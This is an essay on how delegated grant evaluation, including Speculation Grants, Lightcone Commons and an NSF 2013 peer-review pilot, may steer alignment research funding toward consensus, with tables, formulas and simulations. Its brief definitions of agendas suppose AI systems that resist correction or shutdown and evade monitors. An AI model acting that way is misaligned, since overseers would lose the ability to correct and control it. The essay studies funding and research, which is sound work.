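# Does delegated evaluation push alignment research toward consensus and away from novel agendas?

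## What delegated evaluation is and how alignment research is funded

Delegated evaluation means that a research funder has someone else judge the research. Governments do this when they send grant applications to panels of scientists, and private donors do it when they give through a fund. Most philanthropic funding for AI alignment research now works this way. A few very rich people supply most of the money, and staff, advisers and part-time panelists decide which projects get it. Some of these evaluators gain money or reputation when other evaluators later agree with them. They may therefore favour projects they expect everyone to like, which would make it harder for research built on unusual ideas to get funded.

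Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. A system that pursues some other goal is misaligned. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder (now called Coefficient Giving), gave that risk as a reason to prepare in its call for technical research, *Request for Proposals* (2025). Researchers disagree about how to approach the problem, and a sustained line of work built on one view of it is called a research agenda. Mechanistic interpretability studies what a trained neural network's internal computations do, in the hope that people could then detect a bad goal directly instead of guessing from behaviour. Researchers in AI control, which the nonprofit lab Redwood Research pioneered, assume that a model may already be misaligned and design monitoring and restrictions to stop it doing serious damage. The Alignment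 Research Center (ARC) does theoretical work, looking for mathematical ways to explain and predict what a network will do. Corrigibility research studies how to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, even where its goals would give it reason to resist.

These agendas rest on different guesses about the future. Understanding the internals of powerful systems is less urgent if monitoring can contain them. But if these systems will evade any monitor, control gains a few years at most.

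A principal is a donor or agency that has others judge research on its behalf, and an evaluator is any person or AI that does the judging. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so they are the principals and Coefficient's grantmaking staff are the evaluators. There can also be more than one layer of evaluators. *Grantmaking*, a page from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a programme that runs on $12 million from Open Philanthropy and, because it lacks evaluation capacity, considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated. The nominators therefore make the first selection, before anyone at FAR.AI reads a proposal.

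Evaluators' recommendations depend partly on what they gain by making them. An outcome reward depends on how the research turned out, as when a fund manager whose early grants went well gets a bigger budget. A reward can also depend on the principal's own considered verdict, as when a donor looks into a case personally and decides whether the evaluator got it right. An agreement reward is any money, budget or standing that someone gains by matching the verdicts of other evaluators.

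The concern about novel research is strongest when evaluators are rewarded for agreeing with their colleagues. Suppose an evaluator has read an unusual proposal closely, thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being very important, and expects most colleagues to dismiss it. If the reward depends on outcomes, backing the proposal is a reasonable gamble. A principal with time to study the proposal can at least consider the evaluator's argument. But if the reward depends on agreement, the evaluator expects to lose by backing the proposal, and loses even if it is important, unless the colleagues change their minds before the reward is decided.

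Hardly anyone in the field works under one of these in pure form. Salaried grantmakers answer to superiors and donors, usually with no formula. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient, donors tend to know less about the area than the grantmaker and care more about whether a grant excites them personally, so the grantmaker needs an "especially clear and legible case". Donors can also overrule their evaluators, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, has stopped funding some of Coefficient's sub-causes. This already creates some pull toward proposals that are easy to explain, before any other evaluator is involved.

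### Why results are a poor guide

Donors cannot simply reward outcomes in alignment research, because outcomes are slow to appear and hard to read. Much of the research aims to prevent failures in systems more capable than the ones researchers can study today, so a method can pass every available test and still fail on the more capable systems. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety grants are "often hard to judge" and that grantmakers rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Asking peers is sensible, but it lets other evaluators' opinions influence the verdict even when nobody has offered a reward for agreement.

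The research group Timaeus shows how long it can take to learn whether a grant worked, and how other funders' judgments can stand in for results in the meantime. In August 2023, four people granting through Manifund, a platform that gives named experts their own budgets, provided $143,000 to start the group. Three years later, *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund's appeal for more money, presented the grant as a success. Timaeus had grown and had merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. The growth is an outcome of a sort, but the $160 million reflects another evaluator's judgment. That judgment is informative, since Coefficient's staff had three more years of work to look at. Still, an evaluator who gains credit because a bigger funder later said yes is receiving an agreement reward.

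People who have watched the same research for years still disagree about whether it succeeded, so more time would not settle every evaluation. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thanked researchers who had taken risks on ambitious directions that had not, or not yet, worked out. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that ARC's theoretical work had been worth trying, given what people could have known beforehand, but that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people doing it could have done instead. That same year, Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, ran a call for proposals devoted to interpretability. Standards also vary. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* restricts technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent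 systems, which would exclude much useful work on present-day models.

One way to make an outcome checkable is to stipulate what counts as success. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* counts one project as having succeeded only if a government institute, a standards body, a leading AI company or an intergovernmental process takes a costly, documented action based on its results. Anyone can check this criterion, and it suits a tool that companies might adopt, but it suits theory badly because a theorem, or a negative result that kept others out of a dead end, could fail the test for years however valuable it was. Adoption by a recognised body is also a judgement made by established institutions, so the problem of consensus partly returns.

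Luck also makes it hard to judge evaluators by their results. Many of these funders practise hits-based giving, accepting a high risk of failure for the chance of a very large success; the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares it to venture capital. A failed grant is therefore very weak evidence about the skill of the person who made it. Suppose two evaluators each make twenty independent grants, and one picks winners 10% of the time and the other 5%. The better evaluator still has a 12% chance of picking no winners, and the worse one has a 64% chance of picking at least one. To tell them apart, a donor would need far more grants than that and would have to wait years for each to produce results.

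### Who pays and who judges

Manifund's digest, as it stood on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders. The sums are for AI safety as a whole.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Who judges | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Own staff | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Own staff | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Own staff, advising large donors | No |
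| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Own staff | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Own staff, for a pool of donors | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Part-time recommenders | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Part-time evaluators | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | About one full-time person | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Own staff, with an advisory board | No |
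| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Own staff | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | about $10M | Own staff | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Individual experts with budgets | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | One full-time head, part-time advisers | Yes |

Coefficient accounts for $409 million of about $566 million in 2025, or 72%, and for $1 billion of about $1.85 billion expected in 2026, or 54%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would give it a similar share, about 69%. By September 2026, the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion to AI work alone, plus more than $150 million to biosecurity. A hiring notice from earlier in the year (Coefficient Giving, 2026) had made the $1 billion figure for AI look doubtful, because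 it gave around $1 billion as the total for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk together.

Other rows are less certain. Manifund's staff estimated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November the foundation had not published a list of grantees. Without that row, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is 62%, so much of the apparent fall in its dominance depends on a rough estimate. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has taken down. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

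The sums cover policy work, training and building organisations as well as research, and some grants span several years. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reports on its page *Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. That is over a third of the $409 million. Kairos, which trains newcomers and supports university groups, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. About $29 million of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

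The thirteen funders share some donors and judges, so their opinions are not all independent. Moskovitz, a main source of Coefficient's money, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, is paying the rest, and both men also back Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, two of the twelve recommenders listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), are evaluators for Lightcone Commons, as is Richard Ngo, to whom Manifund (2025) gave a budget. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on Schmidt Sciences' advisory board. Few people know the field well enough to do this work, so the overlap is not sinister, but it means that the same tastes can influence an applicant's chances at several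 funders.

At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient says it approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute 12 days after the first conversation. Two grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore has to convince only a couple of people, which is easier than convincing a panel. But if those two find an agenda unpromising, it has lost its best chance of substantial funding.

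Funders also have little time to deliberate. The digest's staff counts total about 140 full-time equivalents across all thirteen funders, including operations staff but excluding part-time panelists. The funding expected for 2026 comes to roughly $13 million per full-time equivalent.

### Funders that search and funders that take applications

Most of the money goes to projects that funders sought out. Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research, Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals it receives, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests. The six funders in the table that take general applications together expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. That share understates how open the field is to applicants, because several other funders invite proposals on subjects they choose. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*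 (2026), a call run with Macroscopic, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make the AI transition safe. Coefficient has open calls for training programmes, events and founders of new organisations.

Applicants can see a funder's preferences in its call for proposals before they apply. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical research, described 21 research areas and marked the funder's favourites with a star and those for which it would set a high bar with a dagger.

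Coefficient Giving justifies searching for grantees in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, where its staff write that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. A grantmaker who notices a gap can recruit someone to fill it, which may well produce work that no applicant would have proposed. But grantmakers can only fill the gaps they see, and a researcher with an unfamiliar view of the problem may never come up in their conversations. That researcher can still apply to open funding rounds, though the odds are poor and the grants are small. grantmaking.ai, a new programme under Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications in its first round, at about $30,000 each. The Corrigibility Research Fund awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

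Some funders try to overcome both limits by giving many people their own grant budgets and letting each decide alone what to fund. Manifund started its 2025 programme with ten such people, mostly working researchers, each with at least $100,000 to grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger Speculation Grants programme gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each.

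## Schemes that reward evaluators for matching other evaluators

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants programme, a panel decides at the next funding round how valuable each grant was, and the fund adjusts the grantor's budget to match. This usually happens too soon for anyone to know whether the research worked, so the adjustment rewards agreement with the panel. The scheme is an unusually clear example because the fund has published the formula. Lightcone Commons, which launched in 2026, repays some of its grantors in a similar way. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) went further in 2013, when it offered grant applicants a better chance of funding if they correctly predicted how their peers would rank rival proposals.

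### How Speculation Grants work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls the people who hold these budgets speculators. Either Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the programme, or one of the fund's advisers picks each speculator. They include the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger and the philosopher Seth Lazar. According to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, the speculators have about $20 million between them, up from $4 million when the programme began.

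An applicant fills in one form, which goes to the speculators and also enters the applicant for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next main round. A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. The fund expects speculators to tell one another what they have funded, but nobody else has to agree. In an early notice, *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the fund warned that individuals had chosen these grants "instead of a committee that reflects the values of the fund at large".

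The panel evaluates applications in the main round, using a procedure called the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Each panel member, called a recommender, reads applications and, for each one they evaluate, draws a marginal value function, which is a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally slopes down, since the first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $50,000 for an assistant. Recommenders discuss their disagreements in meetings and can revise their curves until the last meeting. Software then uses the curves to allocate the money. In the 2021 version, it cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the application where that recommender's curves showed it would do the most good, until the money ran out. Funders decide how much money each recommender controls, and they can simulate the effects of different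 choices first.

An application can do well in this procedure without majority support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes the results as favouring projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects that all of them agreed on. The 2026 round seems to have allocated $10.4 million differently, since Manifund lists that amount under a "Synthetic Mean Recommender".

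Money a speculator has already given an applicant counts toward the total the panel recommends. If a speculator has given $50,000 and the S-process total is $120,000, the applicant gets another $70,000. If the total is zero, the applicant keeps the $50,000. A speculator can therefore get an odd project started whatever the panel later thinks of it.

### How the panel's verdict changes a budget

The fund values the speculators' grants by running the S-process software again in what it calls evaluation mode. The unit is the "first dollar", which is the value of the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round. Every other dollar counts as less, so a $50,000 grant can be worth at most 50,000 first dollars.

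Of the nine recommenders who let the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their names in 2025, five also appear on its public list of speculators. The fund recuses them from evaluating their own grants. Before its software values a speculator's grant, it deletes any curves that the same person drew as a recommender. Two speculators on the same panel can still evaluate each other's grants.

Tallinn then chooses the settlement budget, S, which is the total sum to return to the speculators. For each grant a speculator made, their budget receives v × S/V, where v is the grant's value in first dollars and V is the total value of all the speculators' grants.

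In the fund's example, a speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. The panel's curves value the grant at 33,000 first dollars, and Tallinn has set S at three times V. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and has $249,000. If the panel had valued the grant at only 5,000 first dollars, she would have got back $15,000 and had $165,000.

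| Panel's valuation of the $50,000 grant, in first dollars | Returned to Alice | Alice's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (the maximum) | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| 16,667 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 5,000 | $15,000 | $165,000 |
| 0 | $0 | $150,000 |

The factor of three depends on everyone else's grants. If Tallinn kept S the same and the panel valued every grant half as highly, V would halve, the factor would double and each speculator would get back the same amount as before. So Alice's budget depends on how the panel rates her grants compared with everyone else's. To grow it, she has to predict the panel's opinions better than the other speculators do.

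Alice can break even on average with an unusual project. Her return rises in proportion to the valuation, so a one-in-three chance of the maximum, with nothing otherwise, has the same expected return as a certain 16,667. The fund describes no negative settlements, so a grant that the panel thought harmful would cost her no more than one it thought useless. A divisive proposal, which some evaluators rate very high and others very low, might do quite well if a single keen recommender can produce a high valuation. The fund's description does not make clear how much one enthusiast counts when the rest of the panel is indifferent. The scheme clearly disadvantages projects that Alice thinks are important but expects nobody on the panel to like.

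### How strong the pull is

Speculators can gain influence but no income. The fund says Alice "never receives any money", and that her budget is only a spreadsheet entry showing how far it plans to follow her suggestions. It tells speculators that the best way to grow a budget is to make grants that the next round will consider highly valuable, but that they may spend some or all of the money on things the S-process is unlikely to value. For example, after gaining $49,000 on the Beta Institute, Alice could put $49,000 into something the panel will think worthless and end up with the budget she started with.

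The panel also changes each round, so it is hard to tailor grants to particular recommenders. A cautious speculator can still pick projects that almost any panel would like. Speculators also have a reputational reason to do this, since the fund warns applicants that a badly evaluated grant can hurt both their own reputation and the speculator's.

Even if speculators ignore all of this and fund what they believe in, the formula still shifts money toward those who share the panel's taste. Take two speculators who each start with $400,000 and spend everything in every round. One has tastes close to the panel's and gets back $1.50 for each dollar granted, while the other gets back 50 cents. After three rounds the first has $1.35 million and the second has $50,000. In practice the gap would grow more slowly, because speculators don't have to spend everything and the fund can top up anyone it likes.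 When the panel is right, this is a sensible way to move money to people with good judgement, but when it has a blind spot, the speculators who see what it misses lose their budgets. This looks like a bigger danger for novel agendas than speculators gaming the formula, because it can happen without bad faith or even ambition on anyone's part.

Speculators also control much of what the panel sees, because a Speculation Grant guarantees that the panel will evaluate an application. Recommenders can add an application that lacks a grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls whitelisting, but this is rare. They will usually not consider an applicant whom every speculator turns down. In its guide to the 2026 rounds, the fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached the panel, so it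 doesn't mean that nearly every applicant gets a grant.

Any of about 40 speculators can approve a proposal alone, so unusual proposals still have a fairly good chance of being funded. Suppose each speculator independently has a 5% chance of funding some strange proposal. The chance that at least one funds it is then 87%. If worry about a poor settlement cut each speculator's chance to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 55%. These numbers are made up, and the true chances are lower because speculators' opinions overlap. But a small increase in each speculator's caution could shut out a good many unusual proposals.

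The fund can change what the speculators look for by changing the panel. It already had separate groups of recommenders for projects on freedom and on fairness, and for 2026 it added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with their own recommenders. It told speculators that proposals past rounds might have rejected could now succeed, and that keeping the objectives of these groups and rounds in mind might help. By the same logic, a panel chosen for its unusual views on alignment would make it less risky for speculators to back unusual alignment research.

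### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who designed the Speculation Grants process and software with Andrew Critch, has since built a platform that keeps much of the S-process but pays its evaluators differently. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains that each evaluator writes a funding order, which is the order in which they would hand out money if they were the only funder. Donors can write their own funding orders, or rank the evaluators and let the ones they trust direct their money. When two participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

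Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, on top of the grants, and the platform takes another 3%. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund listed fifteen confirmed evaluators. On the $45 million expected for the first round, evaluators could receive at most $900,000 in total, or $60,000 each on average. The true figure is lower because Lightcone reduces its fees for large donors and agreed to waive them for one fund in the first round.

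Agreement between evaluators has no direct effect on the fee. Suppose donors have allocated $1 million to an evaluator. If she alone supports a $200,000 project, she pays for all of it and has $800,000 left for the rest of her list. If a second evaluator with $3 million also supports it, the first pays only $50,000 and has $950,000 left. Either way, she directs $1 million and earns $20,000. She might even do better to leave popular projects off her list, so that others pay for them and she can save her budget for projects only she likes. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* complains that everyone in nonprofit funding wants to go last, for much the same reason. By default, though, donors and other evaluators can see each funding order, so they might notice the omission.

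An evaluator has to persuade donors to send more money her way to earn more. That is closer to a reward for satisfying the principal than to an agreement reward, but it could still favour consensus indirectly. Habryka suggests that a donor who does not already trust any of the evaluators should spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates. Donors with so little time may well take agreement among evaluators as a sign of good judgement. Habryka also expects evaluators who avoid discussion to attract less money, partly because discussion shows donors how closely an evaluator's priorities match their own. However, an evaluator whose list copies everyone else's gives a donor no reason to add her, so she can make a much better case to donors by finding good projects that nobody else has found.

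The agreement reward on this platform applies to its direct grantors, who can make grants immediately and on their own authority from a donor-funded budget. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back to the grantor's budget, and the project gets only the amount above that. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the grantor gets none of the $10,000 back.

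This rule disadvantages unusual projects more than the Speculation Grants formula does. Alice could almost triple her money on a grant that the panel rated very highly, but a direct grantor's automatic repayment is capped at the original sum. On average, a grantor gets back 90 cents on the dollar for a conventional project with a 90% chance of support in the next round, but only 20 cents for a strange one with a 20% chance, with no automatic bonus for having spotted it. Habryka encourages donors to raise the budgets of grantors whose grants are rated highly in the round, and to partly repay grants that narrowly missed support. Both would help, but they are up to the donor and still depend on other evaluators' opinions.

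Habryka says direct grants enable more risk-taking, because they insure a project against being turned down in the next round. That is true for the project, but the insurance comes out of the grantor's budget. However, a cautious grantor does less harm here than a cautious speculator, because Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement for a Speculation Grant. Applicants who don't get a direct grant have to wait for the round, but they are still considered in it.

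Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used software from the same team, also adjusted budgets after the fact. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the organisers said they would raise or lower their fast grantors' budgets according to how much value they thought each grant had produced. This came a little closer to rewarding outcomes, although the round was probably too short for much research to finish.

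### The National Science Foundation's 2013 pilot

NSF tied its reward to what its evaluators wanted most, funding for their own research. The number of proposals had grown much faster than the agency's capacity to review them, and review panels were expensive. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* (2013) announced that applicants to one engineering programme, Sensors and Sensing Systems, would review one another's proposals, an arrangement known as distributed peer review. Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, and Donald Saari, a mathematician, had proposed it in 2009 for allocating telescope time. NSF hoped to cut costs and improve reviews without discouraging "highly innovative proposals".

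NSF sorted proposals into groups of about 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review seven rival proposals in their group, and NSF disqualified anyone who missed the deadline. Reviewers wrote comments and gave each proposal a mark from poor to excellent, but the ranking depended on a separate ordering of the seven. NSF told reviewers to use the order in which they thought "the group as a whole will rank them", not the order they preferred.

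NSF then combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for position. A reviewer's first choice gets six points, the second gets five, and the last gets none. Each proposal has seven reviewers, so its score is its total divided by the maximum of 42. A proposal that all seven reviewers put third gets 28 points and ranks above one that four put first and three put last, which gets 24.

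Next came the bonus. For each reviewer, NSF took the seven proposals they had ranked and looked up the order in which the whole group had placed them. It counted how many places apart the two positions were for each proposal and added up the seven differences. The sum, Q, is 0 for a perfect match and 24 for an exact reversal, which is the maximum, Qmax. The reviewer's own proposal then received a bonus:

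B = 2a(Qmax − Q)/Qmax

Here *a* is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals in the group's ranking. A perfect match therefore earns about two places, and an exact reversal earns nothing.

Suppose the group's order is A, B, C, D, E, F, G, and one reviewer is convinced that G, the group's last choice, is the best. Moving G to the top shifts it by six places and pushes each of the other six down by one, so Q = 6 + 6 = 12. The bonus is 2a × 12/24 = a, half of what a perfect match would have earned. Ranking G first therefore drops the reviewer's own proposal by about one place. Smaller disagreements lead to smaller drops. Moving a single proposal by k places, with the rest left in order, gives Q = 2k and a drop of k/6 of a place, so lifting G only to the middle would mean a drop of half a place.

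Losing one place matters little to most applicants. If 15% of 25 proposals get funding, about four succeed, so dropping a place would not change the outcome for a proposal that would have come first or fifteenth. A proposal that would have come fourth might lose the grant. Reviewers do not know their own standing when they write their rankings, so any of them might be fourth. The reviewer has also helped a competitor, because going from no points to six adds 6/42 to G's score, which is worth about three and a half places in a group of 25 accurate reviewers.

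In the blog post *NSF Reviewing Trial Run*, the computer scientist Mitzenmacher (2013) thought that even a bonus of at most two places could be a big deal when so few proposals succeed. Mitzenmacher also found the instructions contradictory, because NSF said the bonus would encourage an honest and thorough assessment but asked reviewers to predict other people's assessments. One commenter called this a Keynesian beauty contest, a game in which each player tries to guess what the others will choose. Another, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, said that reviewers trying to guess the group's view would probably lean on the applicants' reputations, which everyone tends to agree about. On the NSF panels Mitzenmacher had experienced, a lone dissenter quite often persuaded the others. The pilot had no panel meeting and barred reviewers from discussing proposals, so a reviewer who saw something special in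 a proposal could not argue for it to the others.

### What the simulations found

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the design before the pilot began. Their simulation had 25 applicants, seven reviews each, and funding for the top 15%. They averaged their main results over 100,000 random assignments of proposals to reviewers.

Applicants whose proposals are close to the funding line have a reason to rank their best rivals last. Naghizadeh and Liu found that the bonus discourages this. Reversing the ranking changed the fifth-best applicant's chance of funding by as much as 30% without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8% with the bonus, because a reversed ranking forfeits nearly all of it. This is the best argument for rewarding agreement when evaluators are also competitors. However, they showed only that honesty beat complete reversal, not that it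 was the best strategy overall.

The bonus did little to stop collusion. In one simulation, the applicant with the eighth-best proposal ranked a friend's proposal, the sixth-best, first and reversed the order of everything else. This raised the friend's chance by close to 30% and lowered the reviewer's own by about 0.3%, partly because the eighth-best proposal had little chance to begin with. Sincere support for a strange proposal should also do little harm to an applicant in that position, which is mildly reassuring about honest dissent. The pressure to conform falls mainly on applicants who think their own proposals are near the cutoff.

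Honest reviewers could also lose part of the bonus through bad luck. Naghizadeh and Liu showed that the bonus can change the ranking even if everyone reviews well, whereas NSF had reasoned that every proposal would then move up equally. A middling proposal that lands in several weak piles comes top in each and so gets an inflated score. A reviewer who sees the same proposal in a strong pile, and correctly puts it in the middle, then appears to disagree with the other reviewers. The effect was small, changing applicants' chances by around 4%.

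Their most interesting result concerns divisive proposals. They assumed that reviewers see an ordinary proposal's merit with some random error. For a single divisive proposal, they added a further shift of five places, up for about half of its reviewers and down for the rest. All reviewers ranked honestly. A divisive proposal that was really the third best of the 25 was less likely to be funded than if reviewers had agreed about it, while one that was really the ninth best was more likely to be funded.

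A simplified calculation that leaves out the random error shows why. The third-best proposal should beat 22 of the other 24. Half of its reviewers overrate it by five places and rank it first, which adds only two wins. The other half underrate it by five places, which takes away four or five. On average it loses more than one place because it had little room to rise. The ninth-best proposal has room to move both ways, so its average score does not change. But its score varies more from draw to draw, and occasionally enough of its seven reviewers overrate it for it to be selected.

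The simulated reviewers ranked honestly regardless of the bonus, so this damage comes from the Borda count. An agency that abolished the bonus and kept the count would still turn down good divisive proposals and sometimes fund weak ones in their place. The bonus adds a penalty for reviewers who are assigned a divisive proposal. Because they disagree, they cannot all match the group's ranking, and in the simulation they earned smaller bonuses than reviewers assigned only uncontroversial proposals. Real reviewers could respond by ranking a divisive proposal wherever they expected the group to put it. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, Merrifield and Saari considered this the greatest potential concern about their design, and applicants who anticipated it might stop submitting risky proposals.

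Naghizadeh and Liu suggested sending the few proposals with widely spread rankings to a second group of reviewers or an expert panel. They also suggested giving the bonus in another form, such as a lighter reviewing load next time, so that a reviewer's accuracy would not affect their own proposal's chances.

Better assignment of proposals to reviewers would help with the bad luck. In *Simulation Study on a New Peer Review Approach*, Steppi, Qu and colleagues (2018) found that rankings became significantly more accurate when every pair of proposals went to the same reviewer about equally often. But their simulated reviewers make random errors around each proposal's true score and never split into admirers and detractors, so the study doesn't show whether balanced assignment would help a divisive proposal.

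### What happened in practice

*Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* (Singh Chawla, 2020) reports that NSF ran the pilot but did not release the results. A short news summary, *A radical change in peer review*, reported that the pilot had saved the agency time and money, that the reviews seemed about as good as usual, and that officials were considering whether to extend it. We can't tell from this whether the winning proposals were more conventional than those a panel would have chosen, or whether reviewers ranked proposals by predicting other reviewers' rankings instead of by their own preferences.

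Other organisations have tried distributed review since then, and Singh Chawla describes two trials that compared it with ordinary committees. At the European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, 167 applicants each evaluated eight proposals that were also going through the usual committees. The applicants agreed with one another about as often as committee members did. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a trial in 2016 and found no significant difference in how the two methods ranked the same proposals. The Gemini Observatory, another telescope operator, now allocates 10% of its observing time by distributed review.

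The telescopes may have used distributed review without the agreement reward, which would make them a fair comparison with NSF's version, since Singh Chawla mentions no bonus at either observatory. The agriculture institute seems to have rewarded agreement. Steppi and colleagues quote an announcement of the agriculture department's pilot which says that the process "incentivizes unbiased and timely reviews that strive for consensus", though the quoted text gives no formula. Neither trial gave a bonus to some reviewers and withheld it from others, and neither reported separately on unusual proposals, so the evidence that an agreement bonus hurts divisive research still comes from the arithmetic and the simulations.

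In the observatory trial, the researchers deliberately gave each applicant some proposals to review from outside their field. Singh Chawla reports that reviewers with little or no expertise in a subject agreed with one another around 80% of the time. If so, people can match their colleagues' verdicts quite well without knowing much about the research, and a bonus for agreement would often go to them too.

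## Why a reward for agreement favours familiar proposals, and what else can be rewarded

A reward for agreement can lead an evaluator to reject an unfamiliar proposal even after reading and liking it. A simple probability calculation shows when this happens and what the principal loses. Funders could instead reward agreement with a trusted judge, or the eventual success of the research, though these also have problems.

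### A worked example

Suppose a fund asks two evaluators whether a proposal is good, and pays each $100 if they give the same answer. They cannot confer. Each reads the proposal and forms a private impression, which is right 80% of the time. Both also know how often proposals of this kind turn out to be good, a shared starting estimate that economists call the common prior.

Suppose a familiar kind of proposal has a 50% prior chance of being good. If an evaluator likes it, she raises her estimate to 80%. Her colleague will like it with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, so the chance that he likes it too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she is rewarded for agreeing with him, she should therefore say yes.

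An unfamiliar kind of proposal might have a prior of 10%, so out of 1,000 such proposals, 100 are good and 900 are bad. She would like 80 of the good ones and, by mistake, 180 of the bad ones. When she likes one, the chance that it is good is therefore 80 in 260, or 31%. The chance that her colleague likes it too is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.38. If she says no, she has a 62% chance of matching him, so she earns more by saying no to a proposal she liked.

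| Prior chance that the proposal is good | Her estimate after liking it | Chance that her colleague likes it | Answer that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 68% | Yes |
| 30% | 63% | 58% | Yes |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 10% | 31% | 38% | No |
| 5% | 17% | 30% | No |

The switch comes at a prior of 20%, which is also the error rate of the evaluators' impressions. If they were right 90% of the time, it would come at 10%. There is a matching switch at 80%, above which an evaluator who dislikes a proposal does better to say yes. The reward therefore also helps weak proposals get approved when they belong to an agenda that everyone respects. Novelty matters here only because it lowers the prior, so a new idea that everyone already expected to work would do very well.

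Her "no" isn't exactly a lie, since she thinks the proposal is more likely bad than good. But the principal never learns that reading it tripled her estimate of its chance of success to 31%, and a 31% chance can easily justify a grant. If the principal values a success at $1 million, a $100,000 grant has an expected value of about $310,000.

Rewarding agreement also prevents the principal from learning more by combining several evaluators' impressions. Suppose five evaluators honestly report their impressions of an unfamiliar proposal. If it is good, there is a 74% chance that at least four of them like it, and if it is bad, the chance is below 1%. When exactly four like it, the probability that it is good rises from 10% to 88%. With the agreement reward, all five say no whatever they think, so the principal's estimate stays at 10%, and it would stay there even with fifty evaluators.

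The problem gets worse once evaluators realise that their colleagues reason the same way. If everyone else will say no regardless, a lone yes is sure to earn nothing. Always saying no is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Honest answers are also an equilibrium for the familiar proposal, but they match only 68% of the time, whereas evaluators who always said yes would match every time without reading anything.

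Real evaluators usually care about the research, and many would give up $100 to say what they think. How far they conform should depend on how much money or standing they would lose by disagreeing.

### Keynes's beauty contest

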